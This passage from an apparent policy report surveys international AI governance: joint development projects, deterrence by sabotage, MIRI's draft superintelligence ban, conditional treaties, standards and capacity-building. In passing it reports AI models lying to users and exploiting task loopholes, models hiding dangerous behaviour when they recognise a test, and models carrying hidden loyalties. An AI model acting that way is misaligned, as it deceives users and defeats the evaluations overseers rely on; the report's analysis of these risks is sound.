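States could also remove the rivalry by building frontier AI together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing the number of bitter rivals from five to two lowers the risk from 54 to 30 per cent when skill matters and capabilities are public. If everyone joins a single project, there is no competitive reason to cut safety.

An agreement to pool resources is also easier to verify than an agreement to hold back. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify pooling, because members can normally see enough of a joint institution's work to know how it uses their contributions. Most precedents involve less sensitive matters, but in the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community put industries that France and West Germany would have needed for war under common management.

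People have proposed several kinds of joint project, which differ mainly in what happens to developers outside them.

| Proposal | Members | Developers outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | As many states as possible | Must stop developing the most advanced AI |
| CERN for AI | Varies, often European or open to many countries | Carry on |
| Intelsat model | A leading state and selected partners | Outsiders carry on, with less support from the partners |
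| Belfield's partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Rivals carry on, but face chip controls |

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, while work on narrower systems continued elsewhere. It is the only one of the four proposals that would end the race completely, but it needs a worldwide ban on competing projects, and that ban would have to be verified. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres, and a member state could use what its scientists had learned in the consortium to start a secret project at home.

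The phrase "CERN for AI" covers projects with little in common. Ho and colleagues used CERN as the model for a safety laboratory. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the comparison for a plan to give European researchers and companies large shared computing centres. The second kind of project may help Europe compete, but it adds a competitor without slowing anyone down, which increases the risk in most versions of the race model.

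Intelsat was an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The United States led its creation in 1964, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first held 61 per cent of the shares. Other countries joined because they got a share in a network they could not have built alone. An agreement in force from 1973 capped any one member's votes at 40 per cent. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested in 2025 that a project to build AGI could follow this pattern. Such a project is more realistic than a universal consortium, because the leading country keeps a large say and a small group can start without waiting for everyone else. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

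Besides domestic regulation, an agency and the chip agreement, Belfield proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. It would reduce competition within the alliance and could pay for better security than a company would buy by itself, but it would not end the competition with China.

### Would a joint project go faster?

A joint project combines money, chips and talent, so it may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Suppose three companies have 200,000 advanced chips each and a new system needs 500,000. None of them can build it yet, but a merged project can start at once. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because a merger in the model reduces the number of teams without making the combined team more capable.

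International projects can also be slow, as the delays at ITER show. Slowness may be an advantage in a project intended to replace a race, as long as nobody outside it is moving faster. That depends largely on whether members close their national and commercial projects when they join, since otherwise the joint project just adds another frontier AI developer.

Leaving China out of a joint project could raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the version of the race model in which everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is complete, the risk is 80 per cent when an American project leads a Chinese one by 0.2. If a merger among allies widens the lead to 0.6, the leader can be more cautious and the risk falls to 40 per cent. If China responds by merging its own laboratories and narrows the gap to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents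 more likely to race, which is a reason to expect some response of this kind. An allied project could reduce this danger by publishing its safety limits and offering China membership or mutual inspection, but it would then have to give up some of its lead or its secrecy.

### Concentration of power

A single project would remove the competitors who might otherwise keep its managers in check. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of that work and might obey whoever controlled them. The leaders of the only frontier project could then seize power in their own country or dictate terms to other countries. Altman and Brockman, whose company has an obvious interest in the matter, say one benefit of commercial competition is that it prevents power from becoming concentrated.

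This threat doesn't fit easily into the earlier categories. It resembles misuse, because people deliberately use AI to cause harm, but those people have authority over the system, so checks on customers and protection against theft do nothing to stop them. The functions that would help are limits on any one member's votes, audits for hidden loyalties in the model, wide access to its benefits, and rules that require several independent parties to approve important decisions.

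Hardware could also be made to require approval from several parties. Under one proposal, a large training run would start only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Ansari rates this idea as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when one party fails to respond. Many states would also refuse to let a foreign government switch off their chips remotely, since this would give it leverage over them.

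People who fear racing want an institution to limit frontier development to as few projects as possible, ideally one, while people who fear concentrated power want it to keep several that can resist each other. A compromise would be two or three projects that inspect one another and work under common limits. No project could then dominate easily, but the states would still need the difficult verification that a single project was meant to make less important.

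### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that can neither trust nor join their rivals might threaten to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tries to become dominant through AI, others will try to stop it before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to open attacks on power supplies, and bomb a data centre as a last resort. Because each state expects this response, none has much to gain from racing to a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this situation. They also think these powers could make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

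Sabotage makes cheating less attractive, because a secret project benefits a state only if it escapes both detection and damage. If the gain g is 360 and rivals ruin half of undetected projects through luck or routine hacking, the expected gain falls to 180. With L = 40, the required chance of detection then falls from 0.9 to about 0.82. The threat of sabotage thus reduces the demands on inspectors only a little, and deliberate sabotage still depends on detection, because a state can't attack a project it doesn't know about.

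Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run that could lead to superintelligence may look much like one for an ordinary product, and an important advance in method may leave no outward sign. A state could therefore start a conflict over a harmless project, or wait for certainty and act too late. The damage from an attack may also be temporary, since developers can keep copies of a model in several places and spread training among many sites. If one nuclear power bombs another's data centre, the other may retaliate.

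Supporters can answer that deterrence does not require certainty. A government may hold back because an attack is possible, even if it thinks one unlikely. But doubt can also encourage a state to hide its work, protect its data centres or strike first, and any of these would make its rivals more suspicious. Even a policy based on threats would therefore benefit from some international functions. Rivals would need a shared understanding of which projects count as a bid for dominance, a direct line for explaining an unusual training run, and enough inspection to avoid attacking a harmless one.

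## Expecting alignment to fail: prohibition and its enforcement

Shared research, inspections and joint projects can make the development of advanced AI safer, but they let it continue. Some people who fear misalignment want development to stop, because they expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

Others share the fear but do not call for prohibition. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that proposes a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year, which would give researchers and governments more time to deal with the danger.

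Suppose two advisers both think that a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody has found a reliable way to align it. The optimist thinks researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding a method in time, and so puts the overall risk at 9 per cent. The pessimist gives them a 10 per cent chance, and so puts it at 81 per cent. A research programme that makes success five percentage points more likely would lower both estimates by 4.5 points.

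A ban that has an even chance of holding until a method exists, and changes nothing if it fails, would halve both estimates. The optimist again gains 4.5 points, the same as from research, which doesn't require giving up the benefits of advanced AI. The pessimist gains 40.5 points, nine times as much as from research.

### From pessimism to prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has long warned about misaligned AI. Four of its researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defend it with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

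1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity and perhaps kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt.
3. Nobody is on course to find a reliable alignment method before someone builds such a system.
4. Without a method, regulators, defenders and joint projects cannot make the system safe.
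5. States could stop its development if they chose to.
6. They should therefore stop it until a method exists.

The argument for prohibition depends on the claim that no alignment method will arrive in time. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument but expects a method to arrive in time has good reason to prefer research, testing or a slowdown.

Scher and colleagues add that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. But a 10 per cent risk justifies a ban only if less burdensome measures would leave too much of that risk in place, so the case for a ban still depends on some pessimism about those measures.

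Pessimists point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as estimating that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. All this is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how fast they will improve, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

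Scher and colleagues argue that it would be an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research themselves, as optimists often hope they will. They say that early systems may not be good enough, and that systems capable of solving the problem may already be misaligned. They argue this only briefly and do not claim that the plan must fail.

Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, also argues for a ban because, even if one scientist solved alignment, another company or country could rush ahead without the solution. That is true, but a rule requiring every developer to use the solution would address this problem equally well.

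Pessimism about alignment also changes the kind of cooperation needed. In Barrett's scheme, people who expect a solution can treat it as a single-best-effort good, which one actor can supply for everyone, but people who expect none need mutual restraint from every state that could build the system.

### The MIRI agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join later. A technical body would track chips, monitor training and update the rules. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so members would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

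The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The last column of the table gives the time a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that an owner could keep without monitoring.

| Operations in training | Rule for new models | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
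| More than 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23 operations. These limits are strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because methods keep improving. If methods have improved three- to sixfold in the year since the draft appeared, a run at the higher limit would now produce a model roughly as capable as R1.

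Before a monitored run, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Members would also track new AI chips from the factory onwards and could cap their production.

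Letting people run existing models is safe only if those models are not dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought they probably were not. That was harder to believe by April 2026, when, as Miotti reports, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues had warned that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new models, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

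For monitoring, the draft relies on much the same kinds of evidence as any other AI treaty would, and members would offer whistleblowers asylum. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each of these challenge inspections by consensus. The draft does not exclude the suspected country from the vote, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Negotiators could copy that rule, though it might make the United States and China less willing to sign.

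### What a ban needs besides inspection

A ban has to cover every country that could build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably limited the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left to build weapons. On the pessimists' view, a single such exception would defeat a ban on superintelligence. If ten states could build it and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given decade, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40 per cent. Each state's chance would have to fall to half a per cent to bring the combined chance down to about 5 per cent.

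A ban also has to limit research. If training methods improve threefold a year, after three years a single H100 could do more than 16 can today, and the limit on clusters would no longer prevent anything. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Members would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, into training spread over many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

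Restrictions on research are hard to verify because a new idea leaves fewer traces than a data centre. Scher and colleagues' plan for verifying them relies on few people having the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview these people, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Scher and colleagues admit that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers. Inspectors could easily miss such a project, and if the approach succeeded, it might need few of the chips they monitor.

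Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips from its members. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might go ahead anyway and concludes that a ban needs strict enforcement. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. They would have to explain the attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. The same measures would apply to a member that cheated. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

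Scher and colleagues justify these attacks as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. But the Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers would reject extending it to a training run. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a country such as Russia or India could. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but non-members would not be bound by that promise.

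Finally, a ban needs a rule for lifting it. The MIRI draft sets no expiry date and says the halt could last for decades. It suggests lifting the ban once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to carry out the development. The treaty text does not include these conditions, so the Executive Council would decide, and either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

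Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball concludes that a ban would require an official institution to build superintelligence, which would concentrate power in a group of governments. Scher and colleagues partly accept this, since their conditions include a monitored project, but they would want evidence from weaker systems before the project began. That evidence could never be conclusive, because a method that works on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

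### Conditional and immediate bans

Some people want governments to agree now on when they would stop AI development. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect when testers find a specified danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea into a list of treaty provisions.

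Their treaty would set a computing threshold, but crossing it would trigger audits rather than a ban. Government AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and test models during development, with access to their inner workings. Auditors would also examine each developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. The same rules would apply to an international laboratory.

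| Proposal | When development stops | Limits on research | Response to outsiders | When it can resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Immediately, above fixed training limits | Yes | Export controls and sanctions, with force as a last resort | When the Executive Council agrees |
| Scholefield and colleagues | When safety institutes find an unacceptable risk | None proposed | Incentives, mainly trade and shared benefits | When the institutes accept the risk |
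| Miotti | Immediately, for superintelligence | None proposed | Export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation | Not specified |

The conditional treaty is easier to accept for governments that are unsure about alignment, because it requires little of them unless testers find a serious danger. But it works only if the tests detect such dangers. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that recognises a test may hide the behaviour that should trigger the pause. Scholefield and colleagues also say the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but they require a pause only if the institutes find that it is not. This leaves unclear what would happen when the evidence is inconclusive, which may be the most common case.

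Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the test might come after the dangerous model exists. The two proposals therefore differ on how reliable testing is, as well as on how likely alignment is to succeed. Someone who expected alignment research to fail but trusted the tests could reasonably choose the conditional treaty.

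Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international ban. In September 2026, two days after the UN panel published its brief on the breach at OpenAI, Miotti argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning. This position is stricter than Miotti's in 2023. Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023) contains a draft ban on dangerous AI, but Miotti's related proposals that year would have let one multinational consortium train models above the cap. The June 2026 essay does not mention such an exception.

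It can be hard to tell what a ban defined by capability covers. States agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons, before any army had used them in battle. That precedent counts against the objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, that governments cannot ban something that does not exist. But a blinding laser is much easier to define than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the account of an American bill's own sponsors, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem by counting operations, but it would also stop many models that would have been harmless.

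### Could governments enforce a ban?

Supporters of a ban answer doubts about enforcement by pointing to the hardware, since few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but expect sites with fewer than about 100 to be difficult to find.

This is a good answer for as long as superintelligence needs a large data centre. Miotti accepts that it may need far fewer resources within a few years, which could make monitoring impossible. The ban would then depend on the restrictions on research, which inspectors would find hardest to check. Miotti also compares the ban to nuclear non-proliferation, which people doubted, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because several states acquired nuclear weapons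 and deterrence may explain why they did not use them. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop every state from acquiring it.

Another objection is that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that only outlaws would then develop superintelligence, while open research in democracies would suffer. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want legal, respectable jobs, and that a secret project would risk being exposed by its own staff. A ban would probably make the work slower and smaller, but whoever continued it might well take fewer precautions.

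The danger of secret work after a failed ban is a strong reason for an optimist about alignment to oppose a ban, but it hardly affects a pessimist's choice. Suppose a failed ban would reduce the optimist's estimate of the chance of finding an alignment method in time from 90 to 50 per cent, because secret projects share little safety research. The risk after a failed ban would then be 45 per cent. Since the ban has an even chance of failing, the overall risk with a ban would be 22.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent without one. For the pessimist, even a failed ban that removed all hope of a method would raise the risk only from 81 to 90 per cent. The overall risk with a ban would be 45 per cent, still far below the 81 per cent without one.

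### Benefits, surveillance and trust

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up valuable AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They reply that people could keep today's models and specialised systems for medicine or science could continue to improve. This preserves many of the benefits, but not those that only a more capable general system could provide, and the loss grows with each year of the halt. Mindplex argues that one lost benefit would be protection, since a benevolent superintelligence could stop hostile ones. Pessimists would object that this assumes someone knows how to make a superintelligence benevolent, which they doubt.

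The agreement would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres and follow researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse, because they expect one to ten people to control an aligned superintelligence if a company builds one. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse, though they would do little to protect a researcher whose own government wanted to use the rules against dissidents.

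The last objection is that a ban requires trust between great powers, and people want a ban because that trust is missing. Supporters answer that arms control has never required much trust. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits while they were enemies, and they checked each other's compliance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests starting with modest steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

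Inspection can substitute for trust but not easily for a shared belief in the danger, because a government that expects alignment to work has much more to gain by cheating. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Open support for a ban is growing, at least among politicians. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in both the United States and Britain. But when more than 70 British lawmakers asked their government to support a ban, it replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

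The two powers would have to keep cooperating after signing. If they quarrelled over Taiwan, for example, each could refuse to approve the other's monitored training runs. A pessimist would see no harm in that, because the runs could not go ahead without approval. But the quarrel could also block challenge inspections, and an emergency tightening of the limits would lapse after 30 days unless both powers agreed to keep it.

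## Present harms and unequal access: standards and capacity-building

A ban on superintelligence would do little for people whom AI already harms. Even the strict limits in the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and the risk-scoring program behind the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal needed far less computing power than those limits allow.

An international inspector would also have had little to look for in the Dutch case. The harm came from how officials used the program's scores, and only someone who knew the benefit rules and could read the families' files was likely to notice it. In December 2021, eight years after the scoring began, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of applicants' nationality. A quicker response would have required a bolder or better-informed Dutch regulator rather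 than a foreign one.

Labour abuse crosses borders more often. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that an outsourcing company in Nairobi had paid workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter. Kenyan law plainly covers the local employer, but holding the foreign customer responsible is harder. It may still be possible, since Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that content moderators could sue Meta there.

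People who put present harms first tend to ask international institutions for common standards and capacity-building. They want common standards because national rules on AI are often incompatible, so a developer that satisfies one regulator may have to start again with the next. They want capacity-building because many governments can't afford the staff to regulate AI or the equipment to benefit from it.

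### From a principle to a standard

All the G20 governments endorse fairness in AI, but they interpret it differently. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that the EU has treated fairness as a reason to ban facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity in the name of social stability. The EU's final AI Act bans only some uses of facial recognition. Because "fairness" can be read in such different ways, auditors need a more exact standard to check systems against.

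Whoever writes an exact standard for fairness has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Suppose a program screens benefit claims from two groups of 1,000 people, and in both groups it flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of the honest ones. In group A, 200 people have committed fraud, so the program flags 160 of them and 80 honest people. In group B, 100 people have committed fraud, so it flags 80 of them and 90 honest people. An honest person is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but 67 per cent of the people flagged in group A are guilty, compared with 47 per cent in group B, so a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in group B. As long as the fraud rates differ, an imperfect program can't in general equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its flags.

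The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, leaves that decision open. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. According to the think tank CEPA, the standard requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. A company could follow all of these management rules and still use a hiring program that many people would consider unfair.

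Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit the companies. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these auditors since 2025, and national accreditation services check them. In January 2026, for example, the British service accredited the British Standards Institution.

A country adopts such a standard through its own standards institute. Azernews reports that a technical committee in Azerbaijan reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 before the institute added it to the official collection of state standards. Colombia has adopted it too, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects certification to help Colombian organisations win the trust of clients, investors and authorities. Adoption doesn't normally make a standard compulsory, but a legislature can refer to it in a law and a large customer can write it into a contract. The World Bank notes that trade agreements have also encouraged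 countries to use international standards since the mid-1990s, while allowing exceptions for reasons such as health and national security.

Shared standards can save companies a lot of money. If an audit costs $50,000 and ten countries each require their own, a company pays $500,000 to sell in all of them. If they all accept one audit and each adds a $5,000 local check, it pays $100,000. The countries with the smallest markets probably gain most, because a company facing the full cost would leave them out first.

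### Who writes the standards

Poorer countries have little influence over these texts. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating member countries for the May 2026 meeting in São Paulo of the committee above the ISO/IEC group on AI, and only Nigeria and South Africa were African. ISO acknowledges in its action plan for 2026 to 2030 that many of its members in developing countries need support to take part effectively.

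Roberts and colleagues also worry about the influence of companies, which have the least to gain from strict protections. Standards bodies exist mainly to make rules consistent so that businesses can grow, yet the EU's AI Act relies on them to answer questions of value. Inviting more campaign groups may not solve this, because they tend to object less as proposals become more technical, probably for lack of money and expertise. A legislature could reduce the problem by choosing which kind of fairness it wants and leaving only the measurement to engineers.

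### A treaty without inspectors

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has adopted a convention on AI and human rights that would turn some principles into legal duties. Governments that join must take measures to ensure that AI respects equality and the ban on discrimination. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, they must have it documented, give people enough information to contest its decisions and provide a way to complain. Phrases such as "where appropriate" leave governments some room in how they meet these duties. A Dutch parent could have used such rights to find out why the tax authority had singled out the family's claim.

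Enforcement stays national. Each member appoints an independent body to oversee compliance and reports to a conference of all members within two years, then periodically. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it can't send inspectors.

The convention leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and members don't have to apply it to national security. It covers public authorities directly, but each member chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to these companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

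To help with implementation, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* sets out a method for assessing a system's effects on human rights. The assessor looks at where and how an organisation will use the system, consults the people it may affect, judges how serious, widespread, likely and reversible the harm would be, and plans how to reduce it. In the Dutch case, consultation would have meant asking parents how a wrongful demand for repayment would affect them. However, the method is voluntary, and members may adapt any part of it.

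The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The EU and 20 states had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. If the last ratification needed came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

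### Building capacity

Access to a chatbot helps some people much more than others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no clear difference. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while struggling owners did about 8 per cent worse, partly because they asked for help with harder problems.

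Teaching can make access to AI more useful. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which teachers guided secondary-school students in using a chatbot to practise English. Test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 62nd. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot.

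Computing power is more expensive to provide. In March 2024 India approved about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for a national AI programme. By late 2025 the programme offered researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 processors at a subsidised rate of around 65 rupees an hour each. At that rate, a team that needs eight processors for 100 hours to adapt a small model pays about $600. Few poor countries could afford such a programme alone, but several could share a computing centre if they had reliable electricity and engineers to run it.

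Language data is much cheaper. With the help of a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, the African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way* (Adelani et al., 2022), which covers 16 African languages, found that a few thousand high-quality translated sentences could greatly improve an existing model's translation of news. Commercial developers have little reason to collect such data for languages whose speakers have little money to spend, so public or charitable funding makes a difference.

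Standards and capacity-building help each other. Regulators need people who can question a supplier's claims. If an agency has four specialists and each needs three weeks to examine a system, it can check about 64 systems a year. International certificates could replace the agency's general checks on management, giving it more time for local questions, such as whether a loan program works for people without a bank account.

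An £80 million programme that Britain, Canada and other partners announced in 2023 combines several of these tasks. It aimed to create or expand at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities and to help at least ten countries write sound regulations. These targets measure activity, and it is usually much easier to count laboratories and trainees than to show that fewer people suffer discrimination. Governments also may not use the help they are offered. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to put the proposed policies into practice.

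### A new agency or better coordination

Roberts and colleagues conclude that governments should strengthen existing institutions instead of creating a central AI agency. They call the current treaties, forums and standards bodies a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them.

They argue in part that AI poses several separate policy problems. Rules for autonomous weapons have little to do with risk management in an office, so an agency responsible for both would need extraordinarily wide powers, including access to private companies' work. Its mandate might also go out of date quickly, and the companies it regulated would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it.

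They also doubt that governments could agree on one. States see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, which makes them distrust one another, and there are already many international organisations, which are slow to reform. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It also benefited from a consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons, and no such consensus exists for AI. The IPCC could build on decades of scientific cooperation.

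Roberts and colleagues cite climate policy as an example of a better approach. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments relied less on one central bargain and more on action by states, cities and companies, informed by the IPCC's reports. For AI, Roberts and colleagues want institutions to align their goals, share information and agree on who does what. They suggest that the OECD could provide expert guidance for now, ideally at the request of a more representative body such as the G20, because some states may ignore the work of a mainly European organisation.

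They acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. Governments can break promises without much consequence, companies can shop around among competing standards bodies, and small campaign groups can't afford to attend every forum. The argument is also stronger for some threats than for others. Discrimination in hiring, schools and policing does belong to many different regulators. But Roberts and colleagues find no physical bottleneck in AI similar to nuclear materials, whereas Belfield's whole plan depends on advanced chips being one. Someone who fears a few frontier developers could accept the argument about present harms and still want an agency for those developers.

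### What the UN's advisers recommended

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none.

The advisers proposed seven measures: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange where standards bodies could compare their work and find gaps, a network of training and research centres, a global fund, a common framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The exchange would not write standards. The network and the fund would give poorer countries training, computing power and data.

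They considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. They thought governments might need a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They did not set a measurable threshold, so governments would have to judge when that condition was met.

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the policy dialogue in August 2025, but money has been harder to find. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion. That amount is meant for the entire developing world but is only about two and a half times the budget of India's national programme.

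### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with development as its main theme. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brought the total to 37.

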